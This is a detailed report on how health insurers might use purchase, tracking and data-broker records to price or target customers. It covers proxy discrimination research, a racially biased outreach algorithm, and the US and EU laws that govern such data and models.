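- Among people charged the same price, claims should not depend on the group.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues later proved in *What is fair?* (2024) that a price free of proxies can fail all three tests, and that a price that passes the first can still rely on proxies. An insurer can make the groups' prices match by altering its data, but it then has to treat the same tea purchase differently depending on who made it, which looks like direct discrimination. The necessary changes would also vary between insurers, because each has a different mix of customers.

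Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, compare each premium with a benchmark price for that person's own risk. In the tea example, the uniform price of $6,000 is fairer but less accurate, because it is $2,000 away from everyone's expected cost, while the blind model's prices are off by only $1,280 on average. A rival free to use tea purchases could offer non-buyers $4,800 and leave the insurer charging the uniform price with costlier customers.

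Hansen and colleagues prove that beyond a certain point, an insurer cannot make its price classes more alike in their mix of protected groups without moving some premiums away from the benchmark. They also distinguish the insurer's current customers from the wider population that a regulator may care about. If 30% of an insurer's customers belong to group B but it sets premiums using the average cost of a population in which half do, it collects $6,000 from each customer when the average customer costs $5,200. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes an alternative method that can handle several protected traits at once.

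This mathematics is unnecessary for ACA premiums, because insurers may set them using only a short list of factors. Prince and Schwarcz consider such lists one of the most effective defences against proxies, but note that insurers may respond by selecting customers through marketing and plan design. Averaging would be more useful in markets where insurers may use many variables but are barred from using certain traits.

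### The argument for pricing on behaviour

Supporters of behavioural pricing can make a moral case as well as a commercial one. The moral case depends on four claims all being true: people who cost more should pay more, people choose how they behave, purchase and tracking records measure those choices, and higher prices for unhealthy habits will therefore encourage people to change them.

Actuaries traditionally call a premium fair if it equals the customer's expected losses. By this standard, community rating overcharges healthy people to pay for sick ones. But someone born with a serious heart defect did nothing to deserve a higher bill, and laws such as the ACA deliberately spread the cost of such conditions. Prince and Schwarcz argue that pricing through a proxy defeats the purpose of such a law whether or not the insurer intends it. A defender of behavioural pricing can answer that a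 community should share the cost of bad luck but not the cost of other people's choices. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on whether the behaviour was really a choice.

The ACA lets insurers charge smokers more, so the idea that people should pay for some of their habits has legal support. Many other recorded habits are less voluntary. A cashier may skip the gym because of a second job, and a parent may buy cheap processed food because fresh food costs more. In *The Proxy Problem*, Sloan and Warner (2019) raise the broader concern that proxies let one area of a person's life have consequences in another, seemingly unconnected area. Defenders can point out that few choices are completely free, and an insurer could use only habits that almost everyone controls. But it would then have to ignore some of Milliman's strongest predictors, such as bankruptcy and household income, which are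 not lifestyle choices.

Even when a habit is voluntary, the record may not measure it. A shopper may be buying cigarettes for a parent, and a broker may have filled a gap in a file with the neighbourhood average. Insurers can reply that a score only has to be right on average to predict a group's costs. That supports pricing by cost, but it undermines the appeal to personal responsibility, because it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a habit that only their neighbours have. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of averages in a 1978 employment case that Prince and Schwarcz discuss, when it rejected a pension plan that required women to contribute more because women as a group live longer.

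The claim about incentives is familiar from home insurance. Green (2026), in *Why insurers pricing individual risk also erode risk pooling*, explains that the more closely a premium reflects one home's risk, the more reason its owner has to replace the roof or clear vegetation. Judson Boomhower, an economist quoted in the article, argues that this gain has a real downside. In health insurance, people can respond only if they know which behaviour raises their price, and they can't learn that from a secret score built from hundreds of attributes.

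People may also change the record without changing the habit. When life insurers began to examine social media, The Wall Street Journal recommended posting pictures of exercise and avoiding pictures of smoking, according to Prince and Schwarcz. Someone who learned that an insurer counted ice cream purchases could pay in cash. An insurer could reduce this problem by publishing its rules and measuring exercise directly, as Vitality does. Even then, rewards may not improve health, as the workplace wellness trials suggest. The argument is strongest for open, voluntary rewards for habits that people can control and offers little support for secret scores based on purchases.

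### Racial bias in an outreach algorithm

Insurers most readily defend using data for outreach, but this use can also be biased. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The algorithm predicted future medical costs from insurance claims and did not use race.

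An algorithm used to select patients for a healthcare programme treated predicted cost as a measure of need. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The healthcare system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with similar illnesses, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care, so the algorithm ranked them too low. Removing this bias would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

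The researchers worked with the algorithm's developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and this version reduced the bias by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators asked UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to investigate.

The harm in the study came from using cost to decide who needed help. The study does not show that an insurer overcharged Black customers. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so an insurer that used it for pricing might have charged Black customers less than equally sick white customers. The algorithm did not rely on shopping or browsing records, but an insurer that added them and still used cost to measure need could repeat the error.

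### Driving records and car insurance premiums

The nearest documented case of behavioural data reaching a broker and then affecting a price comes from car insurance. The New York Times reported in 2024 that General Motors and other carmakers had shared records of customers' trips, including speeding, hard braking and rapid acceleration, with LexisNexis and other brokers. Kenn Dahl's premium for his Chevrolet Bolt rose by 21%, and an insurance agent told him that his LexisNexis file was one of the reasons. He obtained the file, which listed 640 trips.

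In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling such data without adequate consent, and announced a settlement that would ban the company from giving drivers' data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The trade has continued elsewhere. Rouzer (2026) says in *The Shadowy Databases Used to Deny Access to Affordable Insurance*, a press release from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), that LexisNexis and its competitor Verisk sell insurers driving behaviour data that they get from carmakers.

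LexisNexis has also sold health scores, so a health insurer could obtain behavioural data in much the same way. But car insurers are generally allowed to price individuals on their driving, while ACA insurers cannot use lifestyle to set prices. Hard braking is also more closely linked to a crash than a grocery purchase is to a hospital bill. The case is most relevant to short-term plans and small employers' stop-loss cover, though even there it shows only that such a price increase could happen.

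### How strong the evidence is for each harm

Critics of behavioural data describe several harms, and the evidence for some is much better than for others. The table lists them from best to least supported.

| Harm | Evidence in health insurance | Nearest evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Documented: insurers bought data about members who had not agreed to it | Carmakers sold driving records |
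| Wrong data, or data people cannot check | Documented in brokers' files, but not traced to a premium | Consumer groups found apparent errors in home and car insurance databases |
| Higher prices for ill or poor people | Documented for medical underwriting, but not for behavioural scores | Driving records raised at least one car premium, by the agent's account |
| Loss of pooling | Supported for underwriting in general, with no estimate for behavioural data | Home insurers are moving towards individual prices |
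| Deterred care or online searches | Feared | Some people avoided genetic tests |

People can lose privacy even when an insurer's guess about them is correct and their price stays the same. A correct guess that someone is pregnant may trouble them more than a wrong one, especially if they have not told their family. Attempts to reduce other harms can make this one worse. Prince and Schwarcz warn that an insurer might need large amounts of sensitive personal data to stop relying on crude proxies, and they doubt that this would be worth the loss of privacy.

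The NCLC and two other consumer groups published a report in December 2026 on databases that record home and car insurance claims. LexisNexis and Verisk run the two largest, which cover 90% of the market. Insurers sent about 3.6 billion records to one of them in 2025. Rouzer says the databases appear to contain significant errors, such as claims assigned to the wrong person and questions about coverage recorded as claims. People also had trouble getting their own files.

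Campaigners wrote the report, and it does not cover health insurance. However, an insurer can look up whether someone claimed for a damaged roof, while a broker's guess about someone's diet or appetite for risk is much harder to check. Mistakes in lifestyle data may therefore be at least as common and harder to correct.

The evidence on higher prices concerns medical records much more than shopping. In *Big Data Could Set Insurance Premiums. Minorities Could Pay the Price*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman (2018) warned that insurers might charge more to women who buy Black hair-care products, because Black women have a higher risk of serious complications in pregnancy. This is a plausible example of proxy discrimination, but Goodman did not identify an insurer that had done it. Goodman also said that insurers could not cite any law that would stop them from pricing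 individuals this way, but overlooked the ACA's list of permitted pricing factors. The danger is greater in markets where that list does not apply.

In those markets, some healthy people would pay more, because most people flagged by a cost model turn out not to be expensive. Poorer customers could also face a cycle in which higher premiums cause them to miss bills, and the missed bills then raise their score. Prince and Schwarcz describe similar cycles, in which a setback such as losing steady work makes credit and insurance harder to get. Nobody has measured such a cycle in health insurance.

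The evidence on level-funded plans supports the idea that risk pooling can be lost, but does not show that behavioural data in particular causes the loss. Green reports that home and car insurers are closer than ever to pricing each customer's own risk, although some still use broad categories because detailed pricing is expensive and regulators may be slow to approve it. Health insurers outside the ACA's rules face similar costs, which may also slow their move to individual pricing.

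Evidence that insurance can deter people from seeking care comes mainly from genetics. In the 1990s, researchers found that some people avoided genetic tests because they feared discrimination. Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008 largely to remove that fear. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that proxies could revive it and lead, for example, carriers of a BRCA variant to avoid online support groups or victims of domestic violence to avoid medical treatment. Secrecy could weaken this effect, because people cannot avoid leaving a trace they do not know about, but it could also make people avoid more than they need to. Someone who only suspects that an insurer can see their searches may decide not to look up a symptom, even if the insurer has never bought any data.

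## What United States law forbids and allows

The United States has no single law on health insurers' use of behavioural data. Separate rules cover who may share the data, how insurers run their models, what they may base prices on, and how their decisions affect protected groups. The ACA's limits on pricing protect people best because they apply regardless of what data an insurer holds. Where those limits do not apply, an insurer may be able to use a behavioural score without telling the person it describes.

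| Law or rule | What it controls | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Medical information held by health plans, most clinicians and their contractors | Federal health department, state attorneys general |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Reports on individuals for insurance, credit or jobs | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), states and some consumers |
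| State health-data and data-broker laws | Some of the data that HIPAA misses | State authorities and, in some states, consumers |
| Colorado's external data rules | Insurers' models and their effects | Colorado Division of Insurance |
| ACA rating rules | Individual and small-group premiums | States and CMS |
| State rules against price optimisation | Prices based on something other than risk | State insurance departments |
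| Section 1557 of the ACA | Discrimination in federally funded health programmes | Federal health department, courts |

### Medical privacy law and purchase records

HIPAA, the main federal medical privacy law, does not cover supermarkets, phone companies or most data brokers. It protects a doctor's record that a woman has diabetes, but it generally doesn't stop a supermarket from selling a record that she bought blood-sugar test strips.

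An insurer that buys this record and adds it to the woman's file probably has to protect it like the rest of the file. But HIPAA limits sharing more than it limits underwriting. Venable's *FCRA and HIPAA Concerns in Insurtech Underwriting* (2020), a law firm's guide for companies that build underwriting tools, says that health plans may underwrite using identifiable health information, except genetic information. Plans and their contractors might also consider what people buy, or whether those people vote and file income taxes. Any limit on what the insurer then charges has to come from another law.

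HIPAA also stops protecting medical information once a company has de-identified it. The company can do this by removing 18 types of identifiers, such as names, addresses and dates of birth, as long as it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or it can have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

Krishnan (2026), in *How Data Transformed Small Group Underwriting*, explains how vendors use de-identified records to score small employers. Data brokers replace each patient's name with a code, so a vendor can see that "patient 1125089" appears in both medical and pharmacy claims. The vendor links an employer's worker list to these records and returns a score for the whole group, without asking any worker for consent. Krishnan also cites a podcast about brokers combining pharmacy data with driving records and social media, but this account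 is second-hand and does not identify an insurer that used the combined data.

### When a score is a consumer report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives people more control, but only over consumer reports. The U.S. Code defines these partly by content, which can include a person's character, reputation or "mode of living". A report must also come from a consumer reporting agency and help decide whether someone is eligible for credit, a job or insurance bought mainly for "personal, family, or household purposes". Shopping habits easily count as part of someone's mode of living, so whether the Act covers a score based on them usually depends on how the score's buyer uses it.

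A broker's score that predicts hospital stays is probably not a consumer report if an insurer uses it only to decide which members a nurse should call, but it probably is one if the insurer uses it to reject an applicant. FTC staff wrote in 2011 that a buyer can turn an ordinary report into a consumer report in this way. The seller may avoid responsibility if it could not have expected the misuse and took reasonable steps to prevent it, such as auditing buyers and making them certify how they will use the report.

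LexisNexis appears to rely on this distinction. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *LexisNexis® Socioeconomic Health Scores* states that the scores are not consumer reports and that buyers may not use them to decide eligibility for insurance. The company's *LexisNexis® Social Drivers of Health Insights*, the page for a related product, has a similar disclaimer. These statements support what the company told ProPublica about its contracts, but they do not show whether it checks that buyers comply.

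If a score is a consumer report, the company selling it must follow procedures to make it as accurate as possible, let people see their files and investigate disputes. According to FTC guidance, an insurer takes an adverse action when it denies cover, raises a price or worsens a policy's terms because of a report. It must then notify the customer, even if the report played only a small part in the decision. The notice must name the company that supplied the report and explain the customer's right to dispute errors and to request a free copy within 60 days.

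If a broker's file wrongly lists a bankruptcy, an applicant who receives this notice can find the mistake and challenge it. But the Act protects people from inaccurate and secret reports more than from unfair ones, so it does not stop an insurer from using a real bankruptcy, even if illness caused it.

### Why Milliman's researchers ruled out consumer data

Glab and Niemerg objected to underwriting or pricing with consumer data on the basis of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act does not specifically ban data about hobbies or shopping, but complying with it is difficult because a company cannot easily guarantee the accuracy of a guess based on someone's household or postcode, or correct it when the person complains. Their paper was about life insurance, where an insurer makes a decision about one applicant, so it is less clear whether the same conclusion applies to a group of workers.

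Milliman already sells other records under the Act. The CFPB's *Milliman IntelliScript* lists that part of the company as collecting prescription histories and providing risk scores for life insurance underwriting. People can ask for a copy of their report. Reports that follow the Act may still be inaccurate. *Milliman IntelliScript Violated Consumer Reporting Law, Class Action Says* describes a lawsuit that alleges wrong reports made healthy people look "sickly" and led insurers to deny them cover or quote higher prices.

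A vendor that scores whole groups can argue that the Act does not apply to it. Venable points out that information that does not identify a specific person is not a consumer report, even if an insurer uses it to decide eligibility. A company that only sells software may also fall outside the Act, because its customers produce the scores themselves. A stop-loss insurer can argue that its policy protects an employer's finances and so is not insurance for household purposes.

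The FTC staff's interpretation weakens some of these arguments. Under that interpretation, information without a name can still be a consumer report if someone could reasonably link it to a person. A consumer reporting agency's report on an individual also remains a consumer report if someone later uses it in a commercial insurance deal. Verikai scored each worker before calculating the group's score, so its product was harder to defend as purely group data than a postcode average would be. No court appears to have decided whether group health scores are consumer reports.

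Regulators have considered closing this gap. In 2020, according to the law firm Carlton Fields, a group of state regulators discussed either banning life insurers from using data the Act doesn't cover or giving people rights like the Act's to see and correct that data. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed treating many more data brokers as consumer reporting agencies, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

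### State privacy laws

Some states protect health information that HIPAA does not. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health conclusions that a company draws from other data, such as a guess from someone's purchases that they are pregnant. A company generally needs consent to collect such information for purposes beyond the service a customer asked for, and signed permission to sell it. Both the state attorney general and individuals can sue over violations.

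California lets residents send a single request to all registered data brokers to delete their personal data. The state's Delete Act required brokers to start processing these requests in August 2026. A request could remove a shopper's records before an insurer buys them, but only if the shopper knows about the system and the data is not exempt.

Experian's *U.S. Consumer Data Privacy Notice* says state privacy laws may exempt de-identified data and information covered by HIPAA, the Fair Credit Reporting Act or the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law that also applies to insurers. *Unbridled and Underregulated* (2025), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls an exemption "data-level" if it covers only activities that another law regulates. Some states instead exempt whole companies, which can put an insurer's purchased data outside the state's general privacy law.

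A vendor can therefore cite de-identification to argue both that a group score without names is not a consumer report and that the records behind it are not personal data under state law. The NAIC is revising its model privacy law for insurers. In 2026 the law firm Alston & Bird reported that the working group expected to publish a draft later that year.

### Colorado's rules for insurers' models

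Colorado has some of the most detailed rules on behavioural data in insurance. A 2021 law, SB 21-169, bars insurers from using external data and models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other traits. The state first wrote rules for life insurers. In August 2025 it extended them to car and health insurers, according to Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025).

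The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) took effect on 15 October 2025. For health insurers, external data includes purchasing and social media habits, locations, credit scores, home ownership and readings from internet-connected devices, but not medical records. The state law counts marketing as an insurance practice, alongside underwriting and pricing, so the rules can apply even when every customer pays the same premium.

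A health insurer that uses external data must list each source and model, describe its purpose and record any important changes. Its policies must ensure that the data is credible and relevant, and it must monitor models for drift. The board or one of its committees oversees this work. The insurer remains responsible for products it buys from vendors, so a vendor's promise of accuracy is not enough to comply.

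The insurer also needs a process for answering complaints, which must give people the information they need to take "meaningful action" if external data contributes to a decision against them. This could help people whose data falls outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act, though the regulation does not give them an explicit right to have a broker correct its file. A clinician must take final responsibility when an insurer uses external data to help decide whether to refuse or change a request for treatment.

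Health insurers that use external data had to submit their first full compliance reports by 1 July 2026 and must submit a report every year. An officer signs each report to confirm that the insurer complies. If the officer cannot confirm this, the insurer must submit a plan to correct the problem. Insurers that do not use external data must sign a statement saying so every year. The Division can seek fines, order a company to stop a practice, or suspend its licence.

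These filings could show how many health insurers use bought data, which the NAIC's survey did not establish. But the regulation places the filings under the confidentiality provisions of state law, so the public may never see the details. The regulation does not name stop-loss or short-term insurance, so whether it covers either depends on how Colorado law defines a health benefit plan.

### Rules in other states and a registry for vendors

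Many other states rely on guidance about AI. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 that asks insurers to keep a written programme for managing AI, including tools bought from vendors. About half the states have issued some version of it. The bulletin mainly explains how existing insurance law applies, and does not ban any kind of data. In June 2026 the Texas Department of Insurance issued *Commissioner's Bulletin # B-0003-26*, which reminds all the companies it regulates that decisions made with AI must comply with laws on unfair discrimination.

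These rules apply to insurers, but vendors often hold the data and the details of the models. In December 2025 the NAIC published a draft that would have required model vendors to register before insurers could use their products in decisions that directly affect consumers (NAIC, 2025). According to NAIC minutes (2025), the draft was meant to apply to all kinds of insurance.

Companies asked for changes. One comment letter published by the NAIC (2026) favoured a system that recognises vendors with good practices but leaves insurers accountable for following the law. By March the regulators were considering industry comments that might lead them to require less registration, according to Foley's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026).

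The July draft of NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) made registration voluntary for vendors. Its first phase covers only property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies. Vendors would explain how consumers can see and correct their records, and regulators could stop insurers from using a model if its vendor refused to provide information about it. These provisions would also be useful in health insurance, but the draft would not require a company that scores workers for stop-loss insurers to follow them.

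### Bans on charging what customers will tolerate

In September 2026 Texas warned insurers against price optimisation, the practice of varying premiums for reasons unrelated to risk. Insurers may use it to estimate how much a customer will pay before looking for another policy (Sugrim, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* calls the practice a type of "surveillance pricing", or setting prices from personal data.

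The Texas Department of Insurance reminded companies that the practice already broke the state's insurance code. The department's *TDI issues guidance to safeguard consumers from discriminatory pricing* (2026) mentions home and car insurance, but the Office of the Texas Governor said the rule applied to every insurance product the department regulates. That would include health insurance policies sold under Texas law, but not employers' self-funded health plans.

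The Texas rule restricts only some uses of behavioural data. Suppose two people apply for short-term health cover and each has expected costs of $5,000. An insurer charges the first person $6,000 and the second $6,600, because the second person's browsing history suggests that they rarely compare prices. Texas law forbids the extra $600. Now suppose instead that the second person's shopping records raise their predicted costs to $5,500, and the insurer adds its usual 20%. The price is again $6,600, but the insurer can defend it as a response to risk if it has sound actuarial evidence that the records predict costs, although the prediction could still be wrong for this applicant.

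Other states have taken a similar view. Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026) describes a Maryland bulletin that defined price optimisation as essentially any practice of varying premiums for reasons other than the risk of loss. In West Virginia, the insurance commissioner recently issued a warning of her own but has not explained what prompted it, according to Rabb (2026), in *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*

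General laws on personalised pricing may not cover insurers. New York, for example, requires many businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, but the law exempts companies regulated under state insurance law.

### Testing for discrimination

Colorado's law also departs from the traditional definition of unfair discrimination (ThinkAdvisor, *What Colorado's New Data Regulations Could Mean for Insurers, Agents*, 2023). Using external data that predicts risk may still be illegal if the data is correlated with a protected trait and its use harms people with that trait more than the insurer's costs can reasonably explain.

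Suppose a model leads an insurer to charge Black customers 12% more than white customers on average, while Black customers' claims average 8% higher. Under the traditional approach, the insurer could defend the model by showing that it predicts claims. In Colorado, it would also have to justify the four percentage points that higher claims don't explain.

The regulation requires health insurers to check for unfair discrimination by race, a narrower check than the law might suggest. They must use whatever statistical tests the Division sets, but the regulation does not specify any. In 2023 the Division proposed a test for life insurers, who would have estimated applicants' race from their names and addresses and then compared the results. A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates would have led to further testing. An insurer that approved 80% of white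 applicants and 74% of Black applicants could have had to find out which data caused the difference.

Insurers object that they do not usually record customers' race, and that guesses from names and addresses are often wrong. Regulators can reply that the test compares thousands of people, so it does not need to be right about each one. Insurers use the same argument to defend their own risk scores. Their stronger objection is that a gap alone does not prove discrimination, since groups may differ in health costs. Colorado's definition allows for this, and the Colorado Revised Statutes require the state to give insurers a reasonable time to correct an unfair model.

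The tests also miss models that use only an insurer's own records. The outreach algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues found to be biased relied on insurance claims, not purchased data, so Colorado's rules on external data probably would not cover it.

In July 2024, New York's financial regulator issued broader guidance on underwriting and pricing to all insurers authorised in the state, including health insurers. Under the guidance, insurers should check whether external data or AI disproportionately harms a protected group, whether they have a legitimate reason for using it, and whether a less harmful method would work. The guidance matters less for individual and small-group health plans, because New York does not let insurers vary those premiums even by age. It also does not cover marketing, which is the easier way for insurers to select customers in such a market.

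### Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act

Section 1557 bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Many health insurers receive such money, for example through Medicare Advantage or ACA subsidies. It does not bar them from treating people differently because they are poor, pay bills late or live in a particular area, unless doing so leads to discrimination by a protected trait.

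In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule about tools that support decisions on patient care. It required organisations to make reasonable efforts to find tools that used protected traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Because the rule was aimed at clinical decisions, it could apply to a tool that chooses patients for extra nursing care, but it would not cover a score used only to price a stop-loss policy.

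In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws against disparate impact, which can apply to rules that are neutral on their face. This weakens one of the main responses to unintentional proxy discrimination.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also criticised Colorado's general AI law, which covers algorithmic discrimination and is separate from SB 21-169.

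An executive order cannot repeal a state law. State insurance rules also have unusual protection under the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, because a federal law does not override them unless it specifically relates to insurance. Congress was considering AI legislation in May 2026, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). A broad ban on state AI laws might leave Colorado's insurance rules in place, but Congress could remove them by passing a ban that named insurers.

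### Enforcement so far

No US regulator appears to have publicly punished a health insurer for setting premiums with behavioural data. This could mean that insurers rarely do it, that they do it where the law allows, or that nobody has detected it. A person who receives only a price has little evidence to take to a regulator.

Individuals have sued some of the companies that sell the data. In October 2025 LexisNexis agreed to settle a class action over products that allegedly reported living people as dead. According to the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2025), the plaintiff, Kerry Jennifer Scroggins, claimed that these products were consumer reports. The settlement does not decide whether LexisNexis' health scores are consumer reports.

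In 2025 the FTC could seek up to $4,983 for each violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. An insurer that failed to notify 1,000 rejected applicants could in theory face a penalty of almost $5 million, but the FTC would first have to know that the insurer had used a consumer report.

### An applicant in the individual market

Suppose a 45-year-old woman applies for an ACA plan. A data broker's file shows that she buys plus-size clothing, has an old bankruptcy and searches for information about back pain. The insurer must accept her and may not use any of these facts to set her premium, even if the file correctly predicts high costs. She pays the same as another non-smoker of her age in the same area.

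The insurer might still use the file to decide whether to show her its advertisements. Federal rules forbid marketing that discourages people with significant health needs from enrolling, but she would not know to complain if the insurer never showed her an advertisement. If she lives in Colorado, the insurer must also manage this use of external data and check it for racial discrimination.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act probably does not help her, because the insurer has not refused an application from her. FTC staff treat a marketing list as a series of consumer reports if its criteria are also used in eligibility decisions. In this market, insurers cannot use clothing or bankruptcy in underwriting, which makes it less likely that the Act covers the use of these facts in marketing.

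### A 12-person firm seeking a level-funded quote

If the firm buys an ACA small-group plan, its workers have the same protection from health-based prices. If it seeks a level-funded plan, a stop-loss insurer may charge the firm more or refuse to cover it because of its workers' predicted costs. The firm cannot pass the increase on only to the worker who caused it.

The workers may never learn that a vendor scored them. A vendor that returns only a group score can argue that it has not identified anyone, but this argument is weak for a small firm. Suppose 11 workers had an average score of 0.9 last year. The firm hires one more person, and the average for all 12 rises to 1.4. If the other scores have not changed:

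New worker's score = (12 × 1.4) − (11 × 0.9) = 6.9

Anyone who sees both averages can work out that the vendor expects the new worker to cost almost seven times as much as an average person. Under the FTC staff's interpretation, a worker could argue that the group score is a consumer report because someone can reasonably link it to that worker. The stop-loss insurer could argue in response that the policy covers the business and not a household. Until a court or regulator resolves these questions, the workers cannot count on receiving a notice or a chance to correct an error.

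HIPAA would not prevent the quote either. Krishnan points out that the law protects individuals' information but not statistics about groups, and describes very small groups as a grey area. The firm's best protection is that it can return to the ACA market, where an insurer must offer it a plan at the community rate.

### An applicant for a short-term plan

Applicants for short-term plans have the least protection from health-based pricing, though some states impose their own limits. In a state without such limits, an insurer could legally consider a score built from shopping and bankruptcy records when deciding on an application, if the score predicts costs and its use does not break discrimination or privacy laws.

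But this applicant has a stronger claim to be notified than the workers at the small firm, because the policy is for personal use and the insurer is judging one identifiable person. A broker that regularly supplies scores for such decisions is probably a consumer reporting agency. If so, an insurer that rejects the applicant partly because of the score must name the broker and explain the applicant's right to see and dispute the report. If the report contains medical information, the insurer also needs the applicant's permission before obtaining the report.

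The applicant does not have these rights if the insurer collects the data itself. For example, an insurer might raise the price because its own website recorded that the applicant spent ten minutes reading about cover for heart surgery. The insurer would not have to send the notice required for a broker's score, because no outside agency supplied a report.

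## Rules in Europe and other countries

Governments outside the United States limit insurers' use of behavioural data in three main ways. Australia and South Africa ban health insurers from charging people more because of their habits. Belgium bans insurers from basing price or access on readings from fitness trackers and similar devices. The European Union (EU) will regulate the models that turn data into predictions, with duties starting in December 2027. EU data-protection law already limits how insurers obtain and use all kinds of personal records.

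### Buying personal data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, allows trade in personal data under certain conditions. A supermarket may sell its loyalty-card records if it tells customers and has a lawful basis, such as their consent or a legitimate business interest that does not override their rights. An insurer that buys the records needs its own lawful basis and must normally inform the people concerned within a month. It may not use the records for a purpose incompatible with the one for which the supermarket collected them. Anyone can ask an insurer for a copy of the personal data it holds about them.

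These rules apply to data brokers. In 2020 the United Kingdom's data regulator ordered the credit bureau Experian to change how it ran a marketing database that covered almost every British adult. A tribunal overturned most of the order in 2023, and the regulator lost its appeal the following year.

The GDPR is much stricter about health data, which a company may not process unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this protection broadly. In 2022 it held that sensitive data include facts that reveal a sensitive trait only indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses someone's sexual orientation. In 2024 it applied similar reasoning to purchases, ruling in a dispute between two German pharmacists that an online order for a non-prescription medicine is health data even though the medicine may be for someone else.

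An insurer that buys a record of someone's heartburn tablet purchases is therefore probably handling health data. Records of cigarette or ready-meal purchases are harder to classify because the court has not ruled on ordinary groceries. But if an insurer uses grocery records to predict heart disease, the prediction is probably health data, because the GDPR's preamble includes the risk of disease in that category. The Belgian data-protection authority seems to take a similarly broad view. According to *The DPA approves a draft Act*, a note by the law firm Altius, it regards all data from health sensors and lifestyle apps as likely to be health data.

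### Consent and automated decisions

Consent must be freely given, which is difficult when an insurer will not offer someone the insurance they need without the data. Belgium's data-protection authority acknowledged this problem in 2020 and asked lawmakers for a more reliable legal basis, according to Lexgo's *Explicit consent for processing health-related data by (re)insurers no longer needed*. In response, a preliminary draft law proposed letting insurers process health data without explicit consent in some circumstances. This would end the pretence that such consent is freely given, but it would also take away one of the customer's few chances to refuse.

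The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of insurance. A company may make such a decision only if the law authorises it, a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, and the rules are stricter for health data. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau's score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores applicants for a health insurer could not avoid the rule by leaving the final decision to the insurer.

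Customers can also ask for an explanation. In a 2025 case, a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract. The court held that the company that had scored her had to explain how it had used her data, in terms she could understand. Trade secrecy did not automatically excuse the company from this.

A decision can fall outside the GDPR's rule on automated decisions if an underwriter genuinely reviews each score. Advertising usually falls outside the rule too, because missing an advertisement rarely affects someone as seriously as being refused cover. The GDPR does not require equal premiums, so an insurer may charge a customer more because of what the data reveal if the customer gives valid consent and national insurance law permits it.

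### What the AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk posed by their use. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists as high-risk any AI system intended for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" in life and health insurance. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only minor tasks, but not if it profiles individuals, as a health-cost score does.

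The EU AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a vendor sells a health insurer a score built from loyalty-card records, the vendor is the provider and must manage the model's risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works and test its accuracy. Before selling the model, the vendor must also assess whether it complies with the Act.

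The insurer must assign competent staff to oversee the model, keep its logs for at least six months and tell customers that it uses the model in decisions about them. If the insurer controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. An insurer that builds its own model, puts its name on a vendor's model or substantially changes one takes on the provider's duties as well.

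Insurers must also assess a model's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, a duty that most private companies do not have. The insurer must name the groups the model is likely to affect, the specific harms they could suffer and the ways they can complain. It sends the results to the supervisory authority but does not need its approval. For a loyalty-card score, the insurer might have to record that disabled people would pay more, but this would not by itself prevent it from using the score.

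The averaging method of Lindholm and colleagues requires an insurer to know protected traits such as ethnicity, and one provision of the amended Act addresses this problem. It lets providers and deployers process such sensitive data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. According to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), deployers needed this permission because their own actions can introduce bias. The provision helps an insurer test its prices for bias but does not let it use ethnicity to set them.

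### A ban that may already cover some scores

Another part of the AI Act, the ban on social scoring, may restrict the use of purchase data more severely. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

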